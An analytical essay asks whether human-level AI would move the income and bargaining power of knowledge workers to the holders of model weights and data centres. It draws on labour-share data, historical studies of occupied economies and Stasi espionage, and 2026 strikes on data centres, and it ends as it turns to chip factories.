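# Human-level AI and who captures the returns of knowledge work

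## The question and the argument

Knowledge work is paid work whose value lies in thinking, skill or expertise rather than physical effort. In rich countries, knowledge workers such as accountants, programmers, lawyers and engineers earn much of the national income. Human-level machine intelligence means AI that does nearly all paid cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and more cheaply. The question is who else would receive the money that knowledge workers now earn if such AI took over their work. The recipients might also gain the influence that knowledge workers have because others need them.

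For example, an analyst at a small research firm might write a report on whether a chain of shops can repay its debts. A pension fund pays the firm $10,000 for the report, and the analyst gets $6,000 of it for two weeks' work. The firm pays her because it can't produce the report without her or someone who knows as much about shops. If it pays too little, she can take her knowledge to a competitor.

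Now suppose an AI system produces an equally good report at a cost of $100, which covers chips, electricity, upkeep and an ordinary profit for the company that runs it. The AI company might charge $5,000 per report. Economists would call $4,900 of that rent, which means income above what a supplier needs to stay in business, and it usually comes from scarcity or a lack of rivals. But if five other companies offer AI that is just as good, the price will fall towards $100. The research firm will then keep the difference between that price and the analyst's $6,000 fee, or the pension fund will, once research firms start to undercut each other. To capture value is to keep it instead of passing it on to customers, workers, suppliers or the state. The analyst loses her fee in both cases, and the amount of competition between AI companies determines whether an AI company or its customers capture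 most of it.

### Four steps

The argument that this money would go to the holders of AI has four steps. A holder is whoever decides what an AI system does and receives its income. This could be a company, a state, or someone who took the system.

1. Employers and clients pay a great deal of income for knowledge work, and the ability to do it exists only in people.
2. Nobody can own a person, and good thinking is hard to compel. Whoever wants it has to pay and bargain, which spreads wealth and power.
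3. Human-level machine intelligence does the same work in things that people can own: model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and compute, the chips, data centres and electricity on which the model runs.
4. The income from knowledge work, and the bargaining power that came with it, therefore pass to the holders.

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argued for most of this in *The Turing Trap*. He writes that most economically valuable knowledge has historically been in human brains, and that no brain holds more than a small part of what even a medium-sized business needs to know. A business therefore depends on many people, each of whom has some power over it. A person's knowledge is also inalienable, meaning that no one else can know all of it and no contract can transfer legal ownership of it. A company can, however, own digital knowledge, sell it and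 gather it in one place.

He uses the theory of incomplete contracts to link knowledge to power. No contract covers everything that may come up between an employer and an employee, so they have to bargain when something unforeseen happens, and whoever controls an asset the other cannot do without gets better terms. The analyst's asset is her knowledge of retail. If the pension fund wants a second report at short notice, she can ask for a bonus, or for a say in which clients the firm takes on. If her knowledge moves into a machine, the machine's owner gets the money and the say in such decisions.

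The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Homo Deus*, applied a similar idea to war. Writing in Time (2017), he argued that conquerors could once loot cities and occupy wheat fields and gold mines, but the main economic assets today are technical and institutional knowledge, and "you cannot conquer knowledge through war". ISIS, the jihadist group, took more than $500 million from Iraqi banks in 2014 and made another $500 million from oil in 2015. An army in Silicon Valley would find nothing comparable to seize. Harari gives examples but doesn't test the claim, and scholars have long disagreed about whether conquering a modern economy is profitable. He also credits nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers from fighting each other, so the peace between them is weak evidence for his claim about knowledge. If he is right, Silicon Valley is a poor target because its wealth is in its people.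 Human-level machine intelligence would put much of that wealth into buildings and files, which could make it a better target.

The claim that knowledge work exists only in people is a little too strong. Firms have long owned knowledge as patents, manuals, designs and, lately, software, and Brynjolfsson himself points to the striking growth of digitised knowledge in the first two decades of this century. Yet a firm with a shelf of engineering textbooks still has to hire an engineer to apply them to the case at hand, and the engineer can ask for a share of the returns. Human-level machine intelligence would remove the need for a person to apply the knowledge.

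People disagree more about whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive. Brynjolfsson calls the first automation and the second augmentation, and he thinks augmentation has mattered far more for most of the past two centuries. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and demand for flights grew so fast that the number of pilots rose. Whole jobs are also hard to automate. Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for instance, has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms.

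That count dates from before 2022 and is a poor guide to AI in 2026. The larger problem is that augmentation requires work that the machine cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply as a person. Human-level machine intelligence, by definition, leaves very little knowledge work of that kind. People might still earn money from physical work, or where customers insist on a human being. So Brynjolfsson's history is a good reason to doubt that such AI will be easy to build, and a decent reason for companies to aim at something else, but it gives much less reason to expect knowledge workers' pay to hold up once such AI existed.

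A government could tax the holders and share out the money, and Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could spread its benefits widely. He worries that people who live on a share of the proceeds, and contribute nothing the holders need, would have little bargaining power if somebody decided to cut that share. He calls this the Turing Trap, in which those without power have no way to improve their position. A generous tax system would replace their income but not their bargaining power.

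Control over machines might also last longer than control over people. The next generation of workers and managers will have its own aims, and nobody today, however rich, can buy its talent in advance. But an owner of machines that can build and run more machines would own the new ones too.

Forecasters disagree about how soon human-level AI might arrive. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was among those who expected it within years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, collected forecasts that put it decades away. Part of the gap exists because forecasters define "human-level" differently. The four steps do not depend on when such AI arrives, but an earlier arrival would leave less time to settle who owns it and who taxes it.

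### How much income is at stake

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for work, rather than to the owners of capital and land. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) presents estimates from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. They count wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's earnings that pays for their work. Estimating that last part takes some guesswork, because a dentist with her own practice earns money both from her work and from owning the chairs and drills, and nobody pays her the two amounts separately.

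Labour received 52.6% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. The share varies far more between countries. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026), which uses International Labour Organization data, gives 71.1% for Switzerland, 62.9% for Germany, 55.8% for the United States and 51.3% for China, but 30.2% for Saudi Arabia and 27.5% for Qatar, where much of the income comes from oil and gas. Ireland's share is 29.6%, although it has almost no oil. The usual explanation is that multinational companies book large profits there, many of them on patents and software. If so, Ireland shows on a small scale how the statistics change when companies own the knowledge.

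The level of the labour share in the United States depends on how it is measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure and the lowest since the series began in 1947. This measure covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy, and leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households. The Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* uses a different measure: workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. That share was 49.6% in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. It is lower than the other American figures partly because it doesn't count the income of unincorporated businesses, where many self-employed people work. On both measures the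 American share is at or near a record low. The decline began in the 1970s, half a century before any company sold AI that could draft an analyst's report, so most of it must have other causes.

None of these series separates knowledge work from other work. The labour share includes both a surgeon's salary and a cleaner's wage, so it is an upper limit on the share of income that knowledge workers earn as pay. It also excludes some of the returns to knowledge. If a programmer founds a company and takes dividends instead of a salary, statisticians count the dividends as capital income.

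Human capital is the same stream of earnings seen as a stock of wealth. Karakulah, Lange and Naikal (2021), in *Human Capital*, a chapter of the World Bank's wealth accounts, estimate it as the present value of the labour force's future earnings, where a dollar due later counts for less than a dollar today. For a person who earns *w* a year for *n* more years, at a discount rate *r*, the simplest version of the sum is:

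*H* = *w* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

Someone who will earn $60,000 a year for 30 more years has human capital of about $1.04 million at a 4% discount rate. Karakulah and her co-authors estimate that human capital made up 64% of the world's total wealth in 2018, or roughly $102,000 of the $160,000 per person. That is more than all the buildings, machines, land and minerals combined. Even the World Bank's 2024 edition of the accounts runs only to 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

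Because the estimate depends on expected earnings, it can fall sharply without anybody losing a job. If the same person comes to expect that AI will take over her work in ten years, and that she will earn nothing after that, her human capital drops from $1.04 million to about $487,000, even though her salary and knowledge have not changed. The lost value may go to an AI company's shareholders through a higher share price. It may also go to pension funds through cheaper reports, in which case it will not appear on any balance sheet.

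### The market and seizure

People often confuse two questions about who would get this income. The market question is whether a holder who sells AI, or uses it to sell other things, can keep the proceeds despite rivals, customers, chip suppliers and tax offices. The seizure question is whether someone can take control of an asset by force, theft or legal compulsion. Harari's claim about Silicon Valley concerns seizure. The analyst's lost fee concerns the market, and she would lose it even if no one ever stole a model.

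Whether AI earns high rents and whether it can be stolen are separate questions. A company with few competitors might earn enormous rents from AI that is impossible to steal. Another company's AI might be easy to steal but bring the thief hardly any income, because ten suppliers already sell something just as good. Someone may also seize AI with no interest in the income, to use it against an enemy or to keep a rival from having it.

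Compute is also harder to copy than weights. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so two holders may now compete on price, and each further copy makes rent harder to earn. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough compute can run these open-weight models. A data centre takes years and billions of dollars to duplicate, so it can stay scarce and keep earning rent. It also has a fixed location, where a government can send inspectors or soldiers. Someone who steals weights still needs chips to run them before they can produce any work.

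## Occupied countries: can knowledge work be taken by force?

The second step of the argument is that whoever wants knowledge work has to pay and bargain for it, because nobody can own a person and good thinking is hard to compel. Military occupation is a tough test of this claim, because an occupying army writes the law and can threaten workers with prison or hunger. If occupiers have got as much out of conquered engineers and managers as an ordinary employer would, then force can replace bargaining and the second step fails.

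The British journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest could no longer make a modern state richer. He thought Europe's wealth had come to depend on credit and trade, which a conqueror would destroy by confiscating them. An army could empty the vaults of the Bank of England, but the panic would spread to the conqueror's own banks and merchants, which lent and sold to British firms. If the conqueror left private property alone to prevent a panic, the wealth would stay with its existing owners. Harari's claim about knowledge applies Angell's idea about credit to skill.

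Later scholars mostly based their argument on nationalism instead. They assumed that a modern population would strike, sabotage machines, work slowly and shelter guerrillas until the country cost more to hold than it yielded. The political scientist Peter Liberman called this the quagmire view and set out to refute it in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He examined the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi rule in Western Europe, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can profit from occupying an industrial society.

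His question was narrower than Angell's. He asked whether someone who already holds a country by force can get its people to produce for him, which is also the question in the second step. He left out the cost of the war itself, sanctions by other countries and the strategic value of territory, and he accepted that conquest usually loses money once the war and the reactions of other states are counted.

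### Western Europe under German rule, 1940–44

Germany took far more from occupied Western Europe than the quagmire view predicts. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* collects later historians' estimates. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and countries under German occupation or influence paid for or produced a similar share of its munitions and materials.

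France's collaborationist Vichy government paid Germany for occupying the country. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) calls these charges one of the largest international transfers on record. An earlier version, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (2006), uses a model of economic growth and estimates that the burden was equivalent to the French cutting their consumption by 16% for twenty years. Drafting workers to Germany and controlling wages and prices added to that burden.

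After the First World War, Germany paid the Allies 50 billion marks in reparations between 1923 and 1931, or 83% of one year's gross domestic product, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2008). Vichy paid much more in half the time. Occhino and his co-authors concluded that Vichy's payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

How Germany took the money matters for the second step, because most of the French people and firms that worked for Germany were paid. A truck maker might deliver trucks to the German army and get francs that the French treasury had handed to Germany as occupation charges. Foreign trade worked in a similar way. When a French exporter shipped goods to Germany, the German buyer paid Reichsmarks into a blocked account, and the French authorities paid the exporter in newly created francs, which caused inflation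 in France. The French writer Pierre Arnoult later remarked that the Germans had always bought everything correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

So the occupier did pay, and individual workers and firms kept some of the terms they would have had in peacetime. Scherner and White note that Danish companies earned good profits under the occupation, which Danes hushed up afterwards, and that Dutch industry boomed in the first years on German orders. Germany used force at the level of the state, by making the French state cover the cost. An occupier who can tax a country does not need to compel each engineer separately, because he can hire them with money taken from their compatriots.

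Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production, and Scherner and White attribute such gaps between advanced economies to political factors. Even under a harsh occupation, Dutch farmers produced about 20–25% of the country's agricultural output in secret, though Scherner and White judge that such evasion did not greatly hinder the Germans. An engineer who kept his best idea to himself would have been much harder to detect than a farmer hiding crops or livestock.

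The figures mostly cover trucks, coal, steel and food. Engineers and managers helped produce all of these, but nobody has separated their contribution from that of manual workers.

### Cumulativity and ruthlessness

Liberman measures an occupier's success by cumulativity, which is the extent to which a conqueror can add a captured economy to its own:

*cumulativity* = share of the conquered country's output that the conqueror mobilises / share of its own output that it mobilises

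Suppose a conqueror mobilises 40% of its own output for war and 20% of the conquered country's. Cumulativity is 20 divided by 40, or 50%. If the conqueror produces $100 billion a year and the conquered country $50 billion, the conqueror gets $40 billion from home and $10 billion from the conquest. To raise that extra $10 billion at home, at the 40% rate, its own output would have had to grow by $25 billion, which is half the conquered country's output. If garrisons and police cost $4 billion a year, the net gain falls to $6 billion and cumulativity to 30%.

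Liberman concludes from his cases that counting a conquered country as worth half of a committed ally would be a conservative estimate. But some occupations did worse. Germany gained little from Belgium in the First World War, and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation failed. He attributes both results to the occupiers' unwillingness to repress the population hard enough to make resistance look hopeless.

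He also thinks that economic development makes coercion easier. A peasant can hide his grain and live on it, while an accountant in a city needs wages and a shop that will sell her food. An occupier who controls jobs and rations can tell her to work or starve. Modern transport and electronics also help the occupier get police to a strike within hours and find out who organised it. Scherner and White also report that Germany mobilised the more developed countries more thoroughly than the poorer ones.

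Yet harshness alone did not make occupations profitable. The Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies* recounts a contrast that the historians Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov draw between the two halves of the continent. In Western Europe and the Czech lands, the Germans emphasised war production, which kept those economies running. In Eastern Europe and the Balkans they plundered, which provoked partisan warfare. Normal society collapsed, and in some countries a substantial part of the labour force was dead or gone by the end. The Nazis were at least as ruthless in the east, where they planned to eradicate much of the population. Occupation was profitable where a credible threat of violence stood behind an economy in which people still earned wages and firms still took orders. That is closer to a bargain on terrible terms than to simple seizure, and it fits the second step better than Liberman's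 emphasis on ruthlessness suggests.

### Brooks's doubts about the evidence

The political scientist Stephen Brooks accepts that Liberman disproved the quagmire view as a general rule, and that resistance after a conquest should be investigated rather than assumed. But in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), he doubts that the five cases support as much as Liberman concludes from them.

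Brooks suspects that the choice of cases is biased. A country enters Liberman's sample only if an invader defeated it, held it and tried to exploit it. Countries whose people fight hard or whose armies hold out are less likely to be in the sample, and they would probably also have been the hardest to exploit. France fell within weeks in 1940 and then put up little resistance that hurt German production. Brooks expects that if Germany had conquered Britain, the qualities that had kept invaders out would have made the occupation expensive. This is a fair objection to claims about conquest in general, but it has less force here because the French case still shows that coercing a modern workforce is possible.

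His other criticism concerns the Soviet empire, the only case from after 1945. Brooks cites a RAND study that put the cost of the empire as high as 3% of Soviet gross national product in 1980, with 64% of that, or about 1.9% of GNP, spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that the East European states spent more than this on their armies, which served Soviet purposes. Brooks doubts that these armies were worth much, since Soviet troops had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia and nobody could be sure that Polish or East German soldiers would fight for Moscow.

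Liberman and Brooks also interpret the region's quiet differently. Soviet troops had to intervene on a large scale only three times in four decades, which Liberman takes as evidence that control was cheap. Brooks answers that people may have stayed quiet because so many Soviet troops were there, or because the subsidies bought them off. In that case, the cost of control should include both the troops and the subsidies.

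Brooks has the stronger argument here, although central planning complicates the comparison. Communist economies performed poorly even where no foreign army had imposed them, so part of the poor performance may be due to the economic system rather than conquest. The timing of Soviet gains and losses is better evidence. The Soviet Union transferred substantial resources out of East Germany just after the war, but decades later it was subsidizing its allies. A new occupier can live off machines, stocks and skills built up before the conquest. Germany held France for only four years, so we can't tell from that case how French industry would have fared after forty.

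### Why knowledge might yield less even without resistance

As work in the richest countries shifted from factories towards research, design and management, several scholars expected conquest to become less profitable, mostly because skilled workers would refuse to cooperate. Brooks regards this argument as the quagmire view applied to skilled workers instead of guerrillas.

Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, offered a better version of the argument. He said that a high-technology economy needs free access to information, which in 1990 meant foreign journals, travel, personal computers and photocopiers. An occupier would have to ban these because they also spread subversive ideas, and the ban would cripple the economy he had captured. Liberman answered that the same technology helps the police watch people through cameras, hidden microphones and computer records. Brooks found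 this persuasive. China has since built a large technology industry behind a censored internet, which also supports Liberman's view.

Brooks then gives four reasons why a knowledge economy would disappoint a conqueror even if nobody resisted. One, from the international relations scholar Richard Rosecrance, is that people, unlike land, can leave and take their knowledge with them. The most skilled people usually find it easiest to move abroad. Money can leave even faster. By the time Iraqi forces reached Kuwait City's banks in August 1990, the cash had already been transferred electronically. But Brooks admits that a conqueror who strikes quickly and closes the borders could keep most people in, as East Germany did with its own citizens when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. So flight alone would be a weak reason to consider knowledge workers safe from force.

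Wealth that lies in people's abilities is also hard to ship home, because the conqueror would have to move the people. Armies used to carry off grain and machinery, as the Soviet Union did in East Germany. A conqueror can take a few key individuals, but Brooks thinks moving many more would soon do more harm than good. Machines also lose value when the workers trained to run and repair them stay behind. This makes looting less attractive, but it doesn't stop an occupier from leaving everyone in place and taking a share of what they produce, as Germany did in France.

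Investment is a more serious problem. New products need risk capital, which is money put into projects that will probably fail, in the hope that one success will pay for the failures. Investors provide it only if they expect to keep the profits. Suppose a drug project costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of earning $150 million. Its average return is $15 million, so an investor might back it. If she thinks there is an even chance that the occupier would confiscate a success, the average return falls to $7.5 million, which is less than the cost, and she won't invest. No court or electorate in the conquered country could hold the occupier to a promise not to confiscate. Brooks draws here on the economist Mancur Olson, who called an outside invader a "roving bandit" with a short time horizon and no limits on his power. The occupier could finance the drug itself, but it would then have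 less to invest at home. If it borrowed abroad, lenders would charge a high rate because they could not rely on it either.

Brooks's last reason, which comes closest to the second step, is about supervision. An occupier has to check that people are working, and that they aren't working for the resistance. He can count bricks or tonnes of coal, but he can't see whether someone staring out of a window is working on a problem. Economists call this hidden action. An official could order the analyst who studies chains of shops to hand in a report every two weeks, and check that it arrived and was forty pages long. But he would have trouble telling whether she had looked closely at the one lease that will bankrupt the chain. To find out, he would need another analyst as good as she is, who would also need supervision.

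Ordinary employers have the same problem. They deal with it through bonuses, promotion, reputation and trust. An occupier can copy some of these, but he has to offer something in return. If he relies on closer supervision instead, he may stifle the work. Brooks cites management research which found that centralised, hierarchical firms innovate less, and he expects the same of tightly controlled economies. The Soviet Union grew quickly when growth came from building more steel mills, but it fell behind as skill became more important to growth.

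Knowledge is also scattered across borders. Brooks describes a car with an engine from one country, body panels from another and a transmission from a third. An invader who seizes the transmission factory has to buy or build the rest, and carmakers abroad will look for another supplier because they can't trust him or the roads. Research is spread out too. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. An army that captured one of these companies would get only part of the technology, and the other partners would have little reason to continue.

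Brooks presents these arguments as deduction and says that none is decisive on its own. Some matter only to a patient conqueror. A government that needs artillery shells by spring will not worry about missing drug discoveries ten years later. Hidden action matters even to an impatient one, because an occupier loses good work from the first day and cannot recover it by enlarging the garrison.

### Taking the knowledge without the country

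Instead of occupying a country for decades to get its technology, a state can carry off the experts or steal the documents, and the communist states tried both.

After 1945 the Soviet Union took many German scientists and put them to work on its own territory. Brooks mentions this as the exception to his rule that a conqueror can't ship a knowledge economy home. A state can seize experts and profit from what they already know. But it gets only a few hundred or a few thousand specialists, without the universities, suppliers and colleagues that made them productive. Supervising them is still a problem, and the state needs some way to motivate them if they are to do more than write down what they remember.

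The evidence on theft is much better. From the start of the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany came to rely on spies to keep up. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had a department for scientific intelligence with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Most of the department's informants in the West were male employees, and many were mid-ranking engineers. One informant worked for Texas Instruments.

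Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used a Stasi database that had survived the fall of the regime by luck. It listed 189,725 pieces of information that the Stasi received between 1970 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords on the contents. The two economists used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then calculated total factor productivity for the same industries in both Germanys. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when people find better ways of making things. In simplified form, they estimated

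Δ ln(*A*_West / *A*_East) = α + β × *information received* + *controls*

where *A* is an industry's productivity, Δ means the change over time, and the controls include both countries' research activity and the size of the gap at the start. If the stolen information helped, the gap should have narrowed more in industries where the Stasi had recently received more of it, and β should be negative.

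An inflow of Stasi information one standard deviation larger went with a fall of 6.9 percentage points in the logarithmic productivity gap between West and East Germany. The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the estimate with only those informants who were already active at the start of the period, who could not have been recruited for a later boom. They also used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting, since such a break is unlikely to depend on how an East German industry was doing. Both methods produced somewhat larger effects than the original estimate. Stasi reports should not have affected the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, and Glitz and Meyersson found no effect there.

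Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity as a proportion of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry at 40% of the West German level, for example, would have been at about 35%. In their earlier working paper, they estimated a smaller overall effect and called it modest, so the exact size depends on the method. Even in that paper, the effect in electronics was large, with West Germany's lead at 416% in 1989 and at 562% in a simulation without the spying.

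A state can take valuable knowledge without the owner's consent. But most of the benefit from East Germany's spying came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. This is probably because a stolen chip design is most useful to engineers who could almost have designed the chip themselves. Spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole effort a failure, both for that reason and because the secrecy of the stolen material clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson's figures suggest that this verdict is too harsh, but not that theft could replace engineers. After twenty years of spying, East German industry was still far behind.

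American industrial spies had faced the same limit two centuries earlier. When they toured Britain looking for new machines, they also sought skilled workers who could run and maintain them, and those workers had to be willing to come to America.

### The price of sending soldiers

Even if a conquered country yields a lot, taking it may be a poor use of people and money. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz argue in *Crude Calculations* (2021) that rising productivity increases the opportunity cost of conquest, the value of what the conqueror could have produced at home with the same resources.

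Suppose holding a territory takes 100,000 people and yields $5 billion a year. If each of them could have produced $20,000 a year at home, the conqueror gives up $2 billion and has a net gain of $3 billion a year. If each could have produced $100,000, the conqueror gives up $10 billion and has a net loss of $5 billion a year.

The example assumes that the yield stays the same while the conqueror's own economy grows, which is more plausible for an oil field than for a modern neighbour. If both economies become five times as productive, the territory might yield $25 billion, and conquest would pay again. That depends on how much of the neighbour's growth an occupier can capture. If the growth came from better design, software and management, Brooks's doubts about capital and supervision apply to the part that has grown. Opportunity cost is therefore a stronger deterrent when the neighbour gets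 rich through knowledge than when it pumps more oil.

### How far the second step holds

The second step is wrong if it means that force cannot obtain knowledge work, and Angell and Harari both go too far. Germany took a third or more of the industrial output of two advanced economies, whose engineers and managers kept the factories running. The Stasi got usable technology from people whose employers never agreed to share it.

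An occupier can obtain only part of what an economy would produce willingly. Liberman's rule of thumb, that a conquered economy is worth at least half as much as an ally's, is a reasonable guide for a few years of factory production under a brutal occupier. The loss is probably larger for work that depends on judgement and invention, and it should grow over time as investment declines and people stop volunteering ideas. How much larger is guesswork, because no invader has held an economy like that of the Netherlands today for long enough to show what its designers and programmers would produce under occupation.

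Even a discount gives skilled people some bargaining power, because whoever rules them gets more by offering terms than by giving orders. They are protected because people are hard to move, fund and supervise. Whether any of these difficulties would also protect a file of model weights or a building full of chips is a separate question.

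## Weights, chips and data centres: can AI be taken by force?

The third step of the argument is that human-level AI would do the work of skilled people using model weights and chips, which someone can own. An occupier gets only part of what skilled people would produce willingly, because such people are hard to move, fund and supervise. If model weights and data centres present none of these difficulties, an occupier could take nearly all the returns from knowledge work by force.

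Today a strong country usually does better by trading with a weak neighbour than by conquering it. Most of what the neighbour produces comes from its people's work, and much less from its land, minerals and machines. A conqueror that killed or drove out the inhabitants would destroy most of the country's value. If it ruled them instead, it would need garrisons, get poor work from them and lose a trading partner.

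Human-level AI could reverse this calculation. An employer would pay a person no more than it costs to run AI that does the same job. If that cost is very low, people would have to live mainly on income from property, such as mines and power stations, which can produce as much for a conqueror as for their previous owners. The conqueror could also run copies of his own AI in the captured country, so he would no longer need its inhabitants as workers or trading partners.

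Suppose a country earns $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from work and $40 billion from property. An occupier can take 80% of the income from property but only a third of the income from work, because people work less if he takes more. He gets $32 billion from property and $20 billion from work, or $52 billion in total. If AI changes the split to $10 billion from work and $90 billion from property, the same occupier gets about $75 billion.

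The argument works well for land and ore, which are still there after a battle. It is less convincing for AI, because an army can easily wreck a data centre while capturing it, and a copied model earns little once others have one just as good. If every country can run capable models, minerals, energy and land become the scarce resources, and a conqueror that already has good AI might want a neighbour's copper mines more than its computers.

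### Model weights

A weights file is far easier to carry home than a machine or a person, but a thief also needs compute, electricity and customers to earn anything from it. If the owner runs the model on a million chips and the thief has ten thousand, the owner can do a hundred times as much work with the same file.

The documents East Germany stole were most useful to engineers who could almost have done the work themselves. A human-level model could do much of the engineering itself, so a country with few engineers might gain more from stealing one than East Germany gained from the documents, if it had the chips to run the model.

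The value of a stolen model also depends on how long it stays ahead of what other suppliers offer. Suppose a thief can earn a rent of $100 million a month from it, which is the rent on about 20,400 of the analyst's reports at $4,900 each. Once rivals reach the same level, competition pushes the price down to cost and the rent disappears. If *R* is the monthly rent, *T* the number of months until rivals catch up, and *r* the monthly discount rate, the stolen model is worth

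*V* = *R* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*) / *r*

The table uses a discount rate of 1% a month. The last column assumes the thief needs two months to get the model running and find customers.

| Rivals catch up after | Value if the thief starts at once | Value if the thief starts after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $390 million | $193 million |
| 1 year | $1.13 billion | $928 million |
| Never | $10 billion | $9.8 billion |

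A model that nobody ever matches is worth about 26 times as much as one that rivals match in four months. A two-month delay destroys half the value of the four-month lead but almost none of the value of a permanent one. Thieves therefore have much more to gain if AI progress slows down or one company gets far ahead than if several companies and open-weight developers follow closely behind the leader. A company can also catch up sooner by training its own model on a better model's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities without the weights.

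Even these figures overstate what the thief can expect to earn, because he and the owner may start undercutting each other in the first month. The $10 billion figure also depends on the owner never releasing anything better. But the owner still has its staff, data and compute, and can train the next model. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or build his own research programme, which he could partly staff with copies of the stolen model.

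The calculation leaves out uses that earn no income. Four months could be enough for a government that wants a model for a war this spring, and it may not care that everyone will have an equally good one by autumn.

### Data centres

Data centres were attacked in two wars in 2026. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026).

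The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that the strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. Banking apps across the region stopped working. More than six months later, Amazon had restored only five computing services at each location, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon said it had run out of ways to recover data in Bahrain that customers had not moved before the service went down.

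Iran got no computing power out of this, and it does not seem to have wanted any. In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke distinguishes conquest from coercion. A mugger who knocks his victim unconscious and empties his pockets has made a conquest, while one who demands the money is using coercion, because the victim decides whether to hand it over. Iran's threats were coercion. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that he accused of aiding invasions.

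Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centres that autumn. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) relays a series of claims by the Russian defence ministry, the latest about a strike in Dnipro on the night of 2 December. The ministry said Ukrainian forces had used the site to process intelligence and satellite images, but the extent of the damage was unknown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October, in retaliation for Russian strikes.

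None of these reports describes an attacker who ended up with a working data centre. Drones can destroy a building from hundreds of kilometres away, but only troops on the ground can take one over and keep it running. They would also need to secure a power supply. The UAE's planned complex in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, more than two Hoover Dams produce.

Operators can move computing to another site when a data centre is threatened or attacked. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one client in twenty was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). For the Gulf, the consultant Jesse Marks proposed contracts that would let operators shift critical AI systems to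 allied countries within minutes of a disruption (Semafor, 2026, *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test*). An invader who arrived after such a move would capture the chips but not the models that had been running on them.

Those chips could still be worth a great deal. Each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times. But the former owner knows exactly where a captured data centre is, and can hit it with drones as easily as the invader could before the capture. Suppose the data centre could earn $1 billion a month for five years, or $60 billion in all. If there is a 10% chance each month that the former owner or an ally destroys it, it will survive for about ten months on average, and the invader can expect to earn roughly $10 billion. The invader could earn more by shipping the chips home, if he has buildings and electricity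 ready for them.

### Chip factories

A chip factory looks like a better prize than a data centre because it would keep supplying new chips as the old ones went out of date. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims. American officials have worried privately about what would happen to its factories in an invasion.

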